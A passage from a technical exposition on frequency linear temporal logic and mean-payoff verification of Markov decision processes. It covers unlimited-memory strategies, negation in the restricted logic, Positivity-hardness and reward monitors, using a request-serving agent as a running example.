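No single set of long-run shares can satisfy both parts, since drops cannot take up both at most 0.5% and at least 1.6% of steps. But to meet a bound on a limit superior, the running share only has to come close to that bound again and again. An agent can alternate between acting carefully and acting quickly, making each period much longer than all the earlier ones combined. The running share of drops then keeps swinging between about 0.42% and 1.67%, and both parts hold. Forejt and colleagues therefore give each bound on a limit superior its own copy of the unknowns. Every copy has to satisfy all bounds on limits inferior, because those must hold throughout the run. The strategy follows the copies in turn, for longer and longer periods.

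A designer may also want to optimise an average over runs while guaranteeing that most individual runs meet a bound. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines the two aims in one linear program, with the unknowns split according to which bounds a run will meet. In one example, an investor wants to maximise expected profit and have at least a 95% probability of avoiding a long-run loss.

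Suppose the designer of the request-serving agent wants as many quick steps as possible on average, while at least 90% of runs keep drops within 1% of steps. If every run in the busy zone respects the limit, quick steps make up at most 0.6 × 3.89% = 2.33% of steps on average. The best strategy raises this average by letting some runs break the limit. On entering the busy zone, the agent commits with probability 1/6 to acting quickly forever, and otherwise acts quickly on 7 requests in 15. The average is then 0.1 × 8.33% + 0.5 × 3.89% = 2.78%. Exactly 10% of runs break the drop limit, and they exceed it by as much as possible. An optimised policy can therefore be expected to use the full share of bad runs that the designer tolerates. The strategy also needs randomness to choose between the two behaviours and memory to keep to the choice.

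### When only unlimited memory is enough

An ordinary LTL formula always has an optimal strategy with finite memory. Forejt and Krčál show that frequency formulas do not, using their network service that sometimes closes for maintenance. The requirement is

G F maintenance ∧ G^1 (query → X response).

The service must close for maintenance infinitely often, but unanswered queries must have frequency 0. Queries arrive at random, and the service misses those that arrive during maintenance. Under a finite-memory strategy, the system is a finite Markov chain. If maintenance recurs in one of the chain's closed components, it takes up a positive share of the time there, so missed queries have positive frequency. If maintenance doesn't recur, the first requirement fails. Every finite-memory strategy therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0.

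A strategy with unlimited memory reaches probability 1 by counting its visits to the waiting state and starting maintenance at visits 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Maintenance recurs forever, but it happens only 20 times in the first million visits, and its frequency tends to zero.

Ordinary policies can meet the requirement for any bound above 0%, but not for a bound of exactly 0%. Suppose our agent may spend one step on maintenance whenever it is idle in the busy zone. If it does so with probability ε at each idle step, maintenance takes up a share ε/(1.2 + 0.8ε) of its time. A probability of 1/83 keeps this share just within 1%, and 1/833 keeps it just within 0.1%. These policies have no memory, and maintenance recurs forever under each of them.

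Exact bounds below 1 can cause the same difficulty. In an example from Brázdil and colleagues, an agent must spend at least half of its time on each of two tasks, which are in different rooms. Walking to the other room takes one step, during which it does neither task. The linear program has a solution that gives half the time to each task and none to walking. But an agent that never walks does only one task, and an agent with finite memory that keeps walking spends a positive share of its time walking. If the agent leaves its room with probability 0.02 at each step, it spends 49% of its time on each task. To reach 50%, it has to walk more and more rarely. Chatterjee and colleagues prove in general that, for any solution inside an end component, some strategy achieves the solution's shares on almost every run, even if the actions with positive shares form separate groups.

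Brázdil and colleagues also prove that if some strategy meets a set of bounds on limits inferior with a given probability, then for any ε > 0 a memoryless randomised strategy meets every bound to within ε with at least that probability. In the product, "memoryless" means that the strategy needs to remember only the automaton state. For a single mean-payoff bound, even a memoryless strategy without randomness is optimal. The approximation guarantee does not extend to several bounds on limits superior. Under a finite-memory policy, the share of drops converges on almost every run, so no such policy comes near the swings between 0.42% and 1.67%.

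This affects how to read a minimum. Suppose a detector catches any attacker who attacks at a positive frequency, and the operator requires that every attacker either stops or is caught:

F G ¬attack ∨ G_sup^{>0} attack.

If attackers can choose when to attack, every attacker with finite memory satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the minimum over all strategies is 0, because an attacker with an unlimited counter can space the attacks ever further apart. A minimum close to 1 is a guarantee for any attacker, but a low minimum may come from behaviour that no real system could sustain.

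### How the bound-1 algorithm works

Forejt and Krčál's algorithm has to find such strategies even if the formula inside the frequency operator contains "until". For example, suppose an agent works until it files a report, needs one step to restart after each report, and must satisfy G^1 (working U report). If the reports never stop, the inner formula fails only at restart steps. Filing a report after every 98 working steps satisfies the inner formula at 99% of positions. To reach a frequency of 1, the working periods have to grow without limit.

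The algorithm tries every combination of frequency subformulas that could hold. For each combination, it replaces these subformulas with "true" or "false", which leaves ordinary LTL formulas with ordinary Rabin automata. It then looks for strategies that alternate between accumulating and reaching phases. In an accumulating phase, a new copy of the automaton for the inner formula starts at every step, and each copy must still be able to accept with probability 1. In a reaching phase, no new copies start, and the strategy completes the tasks that the existing copies still need in order to accept, such as filing the report. Positions in reaching phases may violate the inner formula, but they have frequency 0 if the accumulating phases keep getting longer.

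The number of copies grows without limit, but the algorithm only records which automaton states they occupy. Copies in the same state must satisfy the same condition with probability 1. The hard part of the proof is showing that strategies of this simple form are enough. A strategy may satisfy the formula while sometimes making senseless choices, such as declining to answer the i-th query with probability 1/2ⁱ. Forejt and Krčál show how to remove such choices without lowering the probability of success.

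The method does not work for bounds below 1. Some copies may then fail, and different histories may need different probabilities of success, so a record of the occupied states is no longer enough.

### Negation and the minimum

Since Pmin(φ) = 1 − Pmax(¬φ), what matters for verification is whether the algorithm accepts the negated formula. For the frequency operator, the negation follows from the definition. Since frₙ(¬φ) = 1 − frₙ(φ), we have

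lim sup frₙ(¬φ) = 1 − lim inf frₙ(φ).

If G_inf^p φ fails, the limit inferior on the right is less than p, so the limit superior on the left is greater than 1 − p. Therefore

¬G_inf^{≥p} φ ≡ G_sup^{>1−p} ¬φ.

The other cases are analogous. Negation always exchanges limit inferior with limit superior and "at least" with "more than".

The inequality in the negated formula must be strict. An agent that always acts quickly in the busy zone drops a request on exactly 1 step in 60. This strategy satisfies G^p ¬dropped for p = 59/60, as does every other, so the minimum probability is 1. If the negated formula used "at least 1/60" instead of "more than 1/60", the busy zone would pass the test, the maximum probability of the negation would be 0.6, and the minimum would wrongly come out as 0.4. A linear program cannot include a strict inequality directly, but it can maximise x(dropped), and we can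 compare the result with the bound. For the 99% limit, the maximum is 1/60, which is more than 0.01, so the busy zone passes. An agent reaches it with probability at most 0.6, so the minimum is 0.4, as in the table.

Negating "until" is less straightforward. The formula φ U ψ fails if ψ never holds, or if φ fails before ψ has held:

¬(φ U ψ) ≡ G ¬ψ ∨ (¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)).

The part G ¬ψ belongs to the restricted logic only if ψ contains no "until". The negation therefore stays in the logic if the original formula has no "until" on the right of another "until" or under an "eventually", since F ψ is an "until" with ψ on its right. The master's example and the server specification meet this condition. Some formulas that don't meet it also have negations that can be written in the logic. For example, negating a U (b U c) produces the part G ¬(b U c), which simplifies to G ¬c.

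Other formulas have a negation that the restricted logic cannot express. Consider a machine whose steps carry the labels "normal", "alarm", "repair" and "crash". The formula

F (alarm ∧ X (normal U crash))

holds if only normal steps separate some alarm from a later crash, so that nobody made a repair in between. It belongs to the restricted logic. Suppose a formula ν of the same logic expressed its negation, and let N be larger than the number of "next" operators in ν. Take the run that repeats the following cycle forever: an alarm, N normal steps, a repair, N normal steps, a crash and N normal steps. Every alarm leads to a repair, so ν holds.

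The parts of ν outside "always" and the frequency operators depend only on some finite beginning of this run. The parts inside contain no "until", so they depend only on which stretches of up to N steps occur, which of them recur, and how often. Suppose we insert one extra sequence after that beginning: an alarm, N normal steps, a crash and N normal steps. Each stretch of N steps still contains at most one event, no new kind of stretch appears, and one insertion does not change any long-run frequency. So ν still holds although the run now contains an alarm without a repair, which means that no such ν can exist. Forejt and colleagues remark that allowing negation only before labels does not reduce what can be expressed, which is true of frequency LTL as a whole but not of the restricted logic.

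This exception can even help verification. An operator is more likely to require that no crash follows an unrepaired alarm, and that drops stay within 1% of steps. That requirement is outside the restricted logic, so the algorithm cannot compute its maximum. Its negation, however, is

F (alarm ∧ X (normal U crash)) ∨ G_sup^{>0.01} dropped,

which the logic does contain. The algorithm can therefore compute the minimum, which is the number the operator needs.

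The algorithm for the bound-1 logic cannot compute the minimum probability of a frequency requirement G^1 φ, because it would have to handle the negation, G_sup^{>0} ¬φ. The logic allows neither the bound of 0 nor the limit superior in that formula. If φ contains no "until", the restricted logic can be used instead. If it does, as in G^1 (working U report), the algorithm can determine whether some strategy succeeds, but it cannot confirm that all of them do. It can still bound the risk of failure at almost every position in a run. For instance, the maximum probability of G^1 (¬served U dropped) is the worst-case probability that, at almost every position, the next outcome is a drop. For the request-serving agent this is 0, because it serves 80% of requests even with constant haste.

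## Properties the restricted logic leaves out

Inside a frequency operator, the restricted logic allows "next", "eventually" and "always", but not "until". "Next" describes patterns of fixed length, such as a request followed by a success one step later, and the frequency operator measures how often the pattern occurs. "Eventually" adds much less expressive power than one might expect.

### "Eventually" under a frequency bound

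Suppose an operator wants an agent to answer at least 99% of requests, however long each answer takes, and tries

G^0.99 (request → F answered).

If answers occur infinitely often on a run, another answer always lies ahead. F answered then holds at every position, and so does the formula in the bracket. If there is a last answer, F answered is false at every position after it, and the bracket holds exactly where there is no request. For every bound p above 0, therefore,

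G^p (request → F answered) ≡ G F answered ∨ G^p ¬request.

Neither part measures the share of requests the agent answers. An agent that answers one request in a million satisfies the formula for every p, because its answers never stop. So does an agent that answers only requests 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An agent that never answers also passes if requests are rare enough.

The formula does not measure answers because a single answer satisfies F answered for every earlier request. More generally, the truth value of any F or G formula eventually stops changing along a run, so such a formula acts as a constant inside a frequency operator. The operator can therefore usefully count only labels and fixed-length patterns.

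This weakens the server specification of Forejt and colleagues, in which a load-balancer must satisfy G^0.99 (r → X(f ∧ F c)), with r for a request, f for forwarding it and c for a confirmation. By the same reasoning, this is equivalent to

G^0.99 ¬r ∨ (G F c ∧ G^0.99 (r → X f)).

The 99% limits how often the load-balancer can fail to forward a request in the next step. Confirmations only have to keep coming, so one per thousand forwarded requests is enough. The worker's formula, G^0.85 (r → (X p ∨ X X p)), contains no "eventually", and its 85% applies to processing a request within two steps.

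### Requirements that need "until"

A formula that pairs each request with its own answer has to refer to the next event of some kind, however far away. The "until" operator does this. Each formula below should hold at every or almost every position.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent answers a request before the next one arrives. | request → X (¬request U answered) |
| A vehicle yields to a pedestrian until the crossing is clear. | pedestrian → (yield U clear) |
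| A machine takes no action between an alarm and the reset. | alarm → ((¬action U reset) ∨ G ¬action) |
| A patrolling robot does not enter room A again before it has entered room B. | enterA → X (¬enterA U enterB) |

Placing any of these under "always" or under a frequency operator takes it outside the restricted logic, and the result cannot be rewritten as a formula of that logic. For "always", this follows from the insertion argument that excluded the alarm-and-crash requirement in the previous section. A similar argument works for rates. For any N, there are two runs in which successes and drops alternate. In the first run, the agent is idle for 2N steps before each success and for N steps before each drop, and in the second run these lengths are swapped. The next outcome is a success at about two thirds of positions in the first run and one third in the second, but every stretch of up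 to N steps occurs equally often in both. A formula of the restricted logic with fewer than N "next" operators cannot distinguish them in the long run, so no formula of that logic is equivalent to G^0.5 (¬dropped U served).

A catalogue that Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett compiled in the late 1990s indicates how common such requirements are. It gives LTL formulas for eleven patterns, such as "absence", "precedence" and "response", each in five scopes: over the whole run, before an event, after an event, between two events, and after one event until another that may never occur. The table sorts these 55 formulas by what happens if a frequency bound replaces "always".

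| Form of the requirement | Formulas | With a frequency bound |
|---|---|---|
| "until" inside "always" | 24 | outside the restricted logic |
| "eventually" but no "until" inside "always" | 6 | allowed, but the bound measures almost nothing |
| only labels inside "always" | 4 | allowed, and the bound is meaningful |
| a condition on a single stretch of the run | 21 | no "always" to relax |

The 24 formulas include all 22 for the scopes that end with a second event. The other two describe a pair of responses with no forbidden event between them, one over the whole run and the other after an event. The "response" pattern, the most common in the survey of real specifications, is among the six for which a bound measures almost nothing.

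The share is lower in the catalogue of robotic missions by Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), where 4 of 22 patterns have "until" inside "always". Three of these excluded patterns describe robots that patrol places forever, either in order, in strict order or equally often. The fourth requires fair visits, in which the robot may not return to a place before going to the next one. The restricted logic can express that a robot visits several places once in a strict order, because the "until" then applies only from the start of the run.

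"Until" is easier to handle inside a plain "always" than inside a frequency operator. A frequency formula holds either at every position of a run or at none, so one can move it out of any surrounding formula by treating the two cases separately. Forejt and Krčál point out that this removes nested frequency operators but makes the formula exponentially longer. The result combines ordinary LTL formulas with frequency operators that contain only ordinary LTL. A Rabin automaton can check the ordinary LTL formulas, including those with "until", and Forejt and colleagues' analysis of end components handles Rabin conditions and mean-payoff bounds together. With this extra automaton, a modeller can compute the maximum probability that no crash follows an unrepaired alarm while drops stay within 1% of steps. The method does not help when the "until" is inside the frequency operator, as it is when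 the "until" property itself may fail at a bounded rate.

### Deadlines instead of "until"

Many requirements come with a deadline, and a deadline of k steps needs no "until". Let φ U≤k ψ mean that ψ holds within k steps and φ holds until then. For k = 2 this is

ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X (ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X ψ))),

and each further step adds one more layer. The formula contains only labels and "next", so it can stand inside a frequency operator.

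In the busy zone, the next outcome is a success at 89% of positions under the trained policy. With a deadline, a position counts only if the success comes within k steps. Since the outcome is still open k steps after an idle position with probability 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, the share falls to

0.89 − 0.742 · 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

This gives 60% for a deadline of 10 steps. The trained policy satisfies G^0.85 (¬dropped U≤k served) once k is at least 29.

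The version with a deadline counts every position still undecided after k steps as a failure, so it gives a lower estimate of the share without a deadline. Counting undecided positions as successes gives an upper estimate, which can also be written without "until". For k = 60, the two estimates are 88.85% and 89.02%. The gap between them is the share of undecided positions, which is the same for every strategy in the busy zone because how the agent handles requests does not affect their timing. An operator can therefore check G^0.85 (¬dropped U served) even when the agent's choices are not fixed, unless the best or worst share lies within 0.17 percentage points of the 85% bound. If an agent can postpone outcomes indefinitely, the gap may not shrink as k grows.

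The computation required depends on how many situations the automaton has to distinguish. For ¬dropped U≤k served, it only needs to count the steps since the last outcome, up to k. But if requests can overlap, checking that "every request receives an answer within k steps" requires the automaton to track which of the last k positions had requests that are still waiting. There can be up to 2ᵏ combinations, about a million for k = 20. An agent that acts ten times per second and has 30 seconds to answer has a deadline of 300 steps. If requests can overlap freely, that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which is far too many to check.

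### One "until" and when to stop counting

The slave automata cannot handle "until" inside a frequency operator because the number of waiting tokens could grow without limit. This could be a weakness of this construction alone. Forejt and colleagues called the extension to the full logic the obvious next step but expected it to be a major task. Its difficulty depends on what information a good strategy must store about positions whose outcome is still undecided.

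Baier and colleagues answer this for a single formula a U b in *Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties*. We can read one of their examples as an agent that works on one job after another. A quick attempt succeeds, fails or leaves the job unfinished, each with probability 1/3. A careful attempt always succeeds, but afterwards the agent needs a recovery period of k steps on average. The goal is to make "working U success" hold at as many positions as possible. It holds while the agent works on a job that will succeed and at the success itself, but not at failures or during recovery. For k = 2, the shares are:

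| Strategy | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| always quick | 50% |
| always careful | 50% |
| careful after one unfinished attempt | 55.6% |
| careful after two unfinished attempts | 54.2% |

The agent should try a quick attempt first and switch to a careful one if the job remains unfinished. Each unfinished attempt adds a position whose outcome depends on how the job ends, so the ending affects more positions the longer the job takes, while the penalty for recovery stays the same. A strategy that maximises the probability of success at each position would always be careful and reach only 50%.

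Baier and colleagues prove that this kind of counting can stop at some number K, which they call a saturation point. If K or more positions in a row are waiting, an optimal strategy can take the action with the best chance of success. To compute K, let δ be the smallest loss in the probability of success from taking an inferior action, and let e be the largest expected number of steps the agent may need to return to where it was. If e/δ positions are waiting, an inferior action loses at least δ for each of them, or e satisfied positions in total. Taking the best action and then returning loses at most e steps, so it is at least as good. K is e/δ rounded up, or the number of states in which the outcome is still open, whichever is larger.

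In the example, a quick attempt lowers the probability of success from 1 to at most 2/3, so δ is 1/3, and e is 3. This gives K = 9, but K only limits the search, and the best strategy switches after a single unfinished attempt. The algorithm extends the MDP's states with a counter that goes up to K, gives a reward for all waiting positions when a success occurs, and solves an ordinary mean-payoff problem.

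The counter can be very large compared with the model. In the example, the best strategy makes up to k − 1 quick attempts before it switches. If recovery takes 1,000 steps on average, the strategy has to count to 999, but the model still has five states and includes the number 1,000 only in a probability. The algorithm takes exponential time, and Baier and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim of a better bound. Deciding whether the best share exceeds a given value is NP-hard. The computation takes polynomial time if the agent cannot return to the same waiting state before the outcome is known.

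Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, apply this result to frequency LTL. For each end component, their algorithm computes the highest achievable share of steps at which a U b holds. It then checks whether the agent can, with probability 1, reach a component where this share exceeds the bound. This decides whether some strategy satisfies G^{>0.85} (a U b) with probability 1, although the formula is outside both logics for which the previous section gives algorithms.

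The minimum share for a U b follows from the maximum share for a second "until" formula, one for the opposite outcome, provided the agent cannot wait forever. For the request-serving agent, counting is unnecessary because quick and careful handling take equally long. In the busy zone, the next outcome is a success at 80% of positions if the agent always acts quickly and at 95% if it always acts carefully. Every other strategy gives a share in between, so some strategies meet a bound of 85% and others do not.

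### Several "untils" and the Positivity problem

With a single a U b, all waiting positions succeed or fail together, so a longer wait only increases the advantage of the action with the best chance of success. With several "untils", some waiting positions can depend on a success and others on a failure. The better action then depends on the balance between the two groups, which can shift in either direction as the wait grows, so there may be no saturation point.

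Piribauer and Baier use this to encode the Positivity problem from number theory, which asks whether all terms of a linear recurrence sequence are at least 0. In such a sequence, each term is a fixed weighted sum of the k terms before it. The Fibonacci numbers are all at least 0, but the sequence that starts with 1, 1 and continues by uₙ = uₙ₋₁ − uₙ₋₂ has −1 as its fourth term. Computing the terms in order will eventually find a negative term if there is one, but it is difficult to know when to stop if none appears.

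The encoding starts with a game of points. The player receives the current score on reaching a goal and nothing on reaching a state called "fail". To turn the weights of the recurrence into probabilities, one first makes them small. Multiplying uₙ by 8⁻ⁿ and a small positive constant preserves every sign and changes the example recurrence to

vₙ = (1/8) · vₙ₋₁ − (1/64) · vₙ₋₂.

The game has two main states, T and S. From T, the player

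- loses one point and returns to T with probability 1/8,
- loses two points and moves to S with probability 1/64,
- reaches the goal otherwise.

The moves from S are the same with T and S exchanged. Let d(w) be the difference between the best expected payoffs from T and from S when the score is w. The chance of going straight to the goal is the same from both states, so it cancels out of the difference. The negative weight becomes a move to the other state, which reverses the sign of the difference. This leaves

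d(w) = (1/8) · d(w − 1) − (1/64) · d(w − 2),

which is the recurrence. When the score has run out, other actions become optimal, and their chances of reaching the goal are set so that T and S differ by exactly the first terms of the sequence. From then on, d runs through the sequence as the score increases.

The player first collects a random number of points by tossing a coin repeatedly, then chooses between T and S. T is a best choice at score w exactly if d(w) is at least 0. Always choosing T gives an expected payoff that one can compute exactly, as a fraction. Some other strategy does better if and only if the sequence has a negative term.

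The next step turns the score into a frequency. After every goal or fail the game starts again, and the expected length of a round is the same for every strategy. Larger gains and losses of points are spread over several steps, so that each position adds 1, 0 or −1 to the score. Whenever the player reaches the goal or fail, a fair coin toss decides whether the state also carries the label "coin". With "open" short for "neither goal nor fail", the formula is

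(plus ∧ (open U (goal ∨ (fail ∧ coin)))) ∨ (zero ∧ (open U coin)) ∨ (minus ∧ (open U (fail ∧ coin))),

together with a part without "until" for the goal and fail positions themselves. The probability that the formula holds at a position depends on its points and on how the round ends:

| Points at the position | Round ends at the goal | Round ends in "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
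| −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

As in the game, points from rounds that end in "fail" have no effect on average, so the long-run share of positions that satisfy the formula is 1/2 plus half the average number of points per step, counting only rounds that end at the goal. (The paper states this equation the wrong way round, but the sums in its proof give the version here.) The best share exceeds a computable fraction p exactly if the sequence has a negative term. An algorithm that decides whether some strategy satisfies G^{>p} φ with probability 1 would therefore solve the Positivity problem. The formula φ is the same for every sequence, and none of its three "untils" is nested in another.

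The encoding requires both random moves and open choices. On a Markov chain, which has no open choices, Forejt and Krčál's algorithm handles every formula of frequency LTL. Without randomness, Baier and colleagues can compute the best share for a class of formulas that includes φ, in time exponential in the size of the formula's automaton.

### What the hardness result means for verification

Piribauer and Baier's proof works only for strict bounds. The strategy that always chooses T reaches the share p exactly, so the answer to "can some strategy reach at least p?" is yes for every sequence. Raising the bound slightly would work only if the margin were smaller than the advantage from the first negative term, and nobody knows a general limit on how late that term can come.

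This restriction does little to make verifying a policy easier. Suppose ¬φ must hold at a fraction of at least 1 − p of positions under every strategy. A strategy violates this if the limit superior of the fraction of positions where φ holds is greater than p, so the bound in the negated formula is strict. Each round of the game starts afresh, so by the law of large numbers no strategy has a positive probability of exceeding the best average share. Every strategy therefore meets the requirement with probability 1 if and only if the sequence has no negative term. This makes checking an ordinary "at least" requirement over all strategies at least as hard as the Positivity problem, too.

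The encoding of the Positivity problem shows that model checking of full frequency LTL on MDPs is undecidable if the Positivity problem is undecidable. The encoding works in one direction only, so if the Positivity problem is decidable, model checking could still be decidable or undecidable. For the logic with "frequency until", Bollig and colleagues prove that no algorithm can exist, because its formulas can simulate any program, which the Positivity encoding does not do.

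The Positivity problem is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which asks whether a linear recurrence sequence contains a zero. If uₙ is an integer linear recurrence sequence, then so is uₙ² − 1, and its terms are all at least 0 exactly when no uₙ is zero. Piribauer and Baier (2024), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, describe both problems as open for many decades. Mathematicians had solved them for sequences in which each term depends on only a few earlier ones, and for some other special classes. An algorithm for the Positivity problem when each term depends on the previous six would be a major breakthrough in Diophantine approximation, the study of how closely fractions can approximate numbers. Piribauer and Baier also extend the method to several other problems on MDPs, including the probability of never running out of energy. They know of no natural problem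 on finite MDPs with a single weight function and a single objective that has been proved undecidable.

In practice, the hardness concerns extremely small differences. Outcomes in the game arrive quickly under every strategy, so the two deadline estimates can narrow down the best share to any desired precision, but they cannot determine whether it equals p or is slightly above it. Suppose the first negative term in a sequence like the example came at position 100 and had a size of about 1. It would matter only in rounds with a score of about 100, which have a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and choosing S in those rounds would gain at most about 8⁻¹⁰⁰ points. The best share would then exceed p by less than 10⁻¹¹⁵, far smaller than any error in the model's transition probabilities.

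## Counting violations with a monitor

The Positivity problem arises in frequency LTL because one event can decide a formula at any number of earlier positions. For many requirements with "until", however, one event can decide only a bounded number. A small monitor can then count each violation at the step where it becomes certain instead of at the position where it begins, without changing the long-run rate. This works even when the agent's policy is not yet fixed.

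### A monitor for unanswered requests

Consider the requirement that the agent answers each request before the next one arrives, with failures at no more than 1% of positions:

G^0.99 (request → X (¬request U answered)).

The restricted logic excludes this formula because it has an "until" inside the frequency operator. A monitor for the formula needs only two states: "free" when no request is open and "waiting" when one is.

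| State | Label read | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | no request | free | 0 |
| free | request | waiting | 0 |
| waiting | neither request nor answer | waiting | 0 |
| waiting | answer only | free | 0 |
| waiting | request and answer together | waiting | 0 |
| waiting | request only | waiting | 1 (alarm) |

An answer that arrives in the same step as a new request is in time for the old request, because "until" forbids requests only before the answer. It does not count for the new request, because X applies the condition from the next step onward.

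Our request-serving agent finishes every request in the next step, so its requests never overlap. Suppose instead that a request arrives with probability 0.1 in every step, whatever the agent does. While a request is open, the agent chooses at each step between a fast action, which produces an answer with probability 0.5, and a slow one, which produces an answer with probability 0.3. If the agent is always fast, the monitor is in "waiting" at 18.2% of steps. An alarm occurs when a new request arrives in this state and the agent produces no answer, so the alarm rate is 0.182 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.91% of steps. If the agent is always slow, the monitor is in "waiting" at 27.0% of steps and the alarm rate is 0.270 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.89%. Every other strategy has an alarm rate between these two.

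The general procedure for checking such a bound is the same as for the restricted logic, except that the monitor replaces the master and slave automata. A maximal end component of the product is bad if the linear program finds an alarm rate above 1 − p there, and the minimum probability of the requirement is one minus the highest probability of reaching a bad component. The check takes time polynomial in the size of the product, which here has at most twice as many states as the MDP. In the example, the minimum probability is 1 for a bound of 98% and 0 for a bound of 99%.

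### Why the two counts agree

Let Vₙ be the number of positions before n at which the inner formula fails, and Aₙ the number of alarms before n. An alarm means that the agent did not answer the previous request in time, so the inner formula fails at that request's position. Each alarm belongs to a different request, so Aₙ ≤ Vₙ.

Now take a violation that begins before n but has caused no alarm before n. It must belong to the last request before n, because the next request would have triggered the alarm for any earlier one. There is at most one such violation, so

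0 ≤ Vₙ − Aₙ ≤ 1.

The difference divided by n tends to zero as n grows. This holds on every run, so the strategy may use unlimited memory, and the requirement may use either the limit inferior or the limit superior.

The same argument works if up to K positions can be open at once, provided the monitor counts them and adds 1 for each violated position when an event settles it. The two counts then differ by at most K. The slave automata of Forejt and colleagues meet this condition for every formula of the restricted logic, because "next" operators limit how long a token can wait. "Until" sets no such limit, so something else must limit the number of open positions. In the request formula, each new request closes the previous one. In other cases the model provides the limit, for example if no job lasts longer than 20 steps.

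### When one event settles many positions

The patrol requirement "do not enter room A again before entering room B" has the same form as the request formula, so the same monitor works with different labels. The pedestrian requirement, pedestrian → (yield U clear), is different. Suppose a pedestrian is present for 20 steps, and the vehicle yields for the first 19 but drives on at the 20th. The formula fails at all 20 positions, but a monitor that raises an alarm when the vehicle drives on counts one violation.

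An operator may well prefer to count one violation per pedestrian. The specification should then encode this, for instance by attaching the label "pedestrian" only to the first step of each encounter. Similarly, if a machine raises several alarms before a reset, a single forbidden action violates the requirement for all of them.

The share of positions where a formula holds or fails can be much larger than the share of steps with an event that decides it. In the busy zone, the formula ¬dropped U served fails at 11% of positions under the trained policy, but drops occur at only 0.92% of steps, because each drop makes the formula fail at 12 positions on average. Baier and colleagues give a more extreme example with no randomness, in which a path repeats blocks of the form a…abc and doubles the number of a's each time. The share of positions where a U b holds tends to 1, while the share of b's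 tends to 0. A monitor that gave a reward of 1 for each success would therefore measure a rate of zero on a run that satisfies the formula almost everywhere.

Adding all open positions to the total at once would correct it, but a finite monitor cannot store an unbounded count. The strategy may need the count too, because the count determines how much depends on the next event. For a single "until", the saturation point from the previous section limits the count, but for several, the count may have no limit.

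### Failures per request

Rewards can also express a limit on drops per request, even before the agent's policy is fixed. The monitor adds 1 for every drop and subtracts the tolerated fraction t for every request. After n steps, the average reward per step is (Dₙ − t · Rₙ)/n, where Dₙ and Rₙ are the numbers of drops and requests so far. If requests occur in a positive fraction of steps in the long run, the long-run average reward is at most 0 exactly when the agent drops at most a fraction t of requests in the long run.

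Requests take up 1/12 of steps in the busy zone, so for a 10% limit the trained policy scores (0.11 − 0.10)/12 ≈ 0.00083 per step.

| Policy | Drops per request | Score for a 10% limit | Score for a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| always careful | 5% | −0.0042 | −0.0083 |
| trained | 11% | +0.00083 | −0.0033 |
| always quick | 20% | +0.0083 | +0.0042 |

The trained policy fails the 10% limit but meets the 15% limit. The always-careful strategy meets both. Every score in the quiet zone is 0, which counts as a pass.

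When requests are rare, the long-run score can be 0 even if the agent fails every one. If only one request arrives and the agent drops it, the score is 0 and the run passes. The score also tends to 0 if requests arrive at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, even if the agent drops them all. A designer who searches for a strategy with a score of at most 0 could therefore end up with one that makes requests increasingly rare.

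Verification over all strategies avoids this weakness. If some strategy could keep the drop share above t while requests became ever rarer, another could keep it above t without the growing pauses between requests, and would score above 0. A highest score of 0 or less therefore rules out both strategies.

### Ratio objectives

One can also optimise the ratio itself. This is what von Essen and Jobstmann (2011), in *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives*, do with two cost functions c₁ and c₂. The value of a run is

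lim_{m→∞} lim inf_{l→∞} (c₁ summed from step m to l) / (1 + c₂ summed from step m to l).

For our agent, c₁ is 1 at a drop and c₂ is 1 at a request. The outer limit discards any finite beginning of the run. The added 1 prevents division by zero and has no effect in the limit if requests never stop. A run with finitely many requests has the value 0. If requests keep coming but become ever rarer, and the agent drops them all, the run has the value 1, though these drops would not be visible in the average reward.

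If c₂ stops growing while c₁ keeps growing, the value is infinite. This can happen in von Essen and Jobstmann's example, where a server should minimise the ratio of requests to useful acknowledgements. If the server stops acknowledging requests while they keep arriving, the value is infinite. One of the server's two clients sends requests more often when they are ignored. After an unacknowledged request, this client sends another within the next two steps with probability 31/32 if the server continues to ignore it. The frequency of requests therefore depends on how the server behaves, so no fixed factor converts a limit per request into a limit per step.

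The optimal strategy needs neither memory nor randomness. Von Essen and Jobstmann find it in polynomial time with a fractional linear program, which optimises a quotient of two linear expressions. One can solve such a program by solving a series of ordinary linear programs. In our example, this means trying a tolerated fraction t, checking the sign of the best score and adjusting t.

The definition uses the limit inferior, which takes the lowest recurring value of the ratio and is therefore lenient when the ratio measures failures. The agent from the second section whose drops per request swing between 10% and 15% would get 10%. The objective is also an expected value over runs, so to check a limit on each run, one should apply the test to each end component separately.

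Some ratio methods cannot use the number of requests as the denominator. *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) optimises reward per unit of cost together with an LTL task, and requires every action to have a positive cost. The method can therefore handle drops per unit of energy, since every step uses some energy, but not drops per request, since most steps have no request.

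### Several requirements at once

An operator may want at most 1% alarms, at most 10% dropped requests, and maintenance that happens infinitely often. The product then combines the MDP, a monitor for each of the two rate limits, and the automaton for G F maintenance, so it can be as large as their sizes multiplied together. Forejt and colleagues' analysis of end components can then be used to decide whether some strategy meets all three requirements on the same run.

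Verification over all strategies is often simpler. A run violates the combined requirement if it violates any part, so an end component is bad if any one alarm rate can exceed its limit there. Each limit can therefore be checked separately with its own linear program.

Conditional guarantees require a joint computation. Suppose an operator knows only that a retrained policy will act quickly on at most a third of requests in the long run, and wants to know whether this keeps drops within 10% of requests. The operator can use the linear program to search for long-run shares that satisfy the assumption but exceed the limit. None exist, because the drop share is at most 0.05 + 0.15/3 = 0.10, so the operator can approve all such policies.

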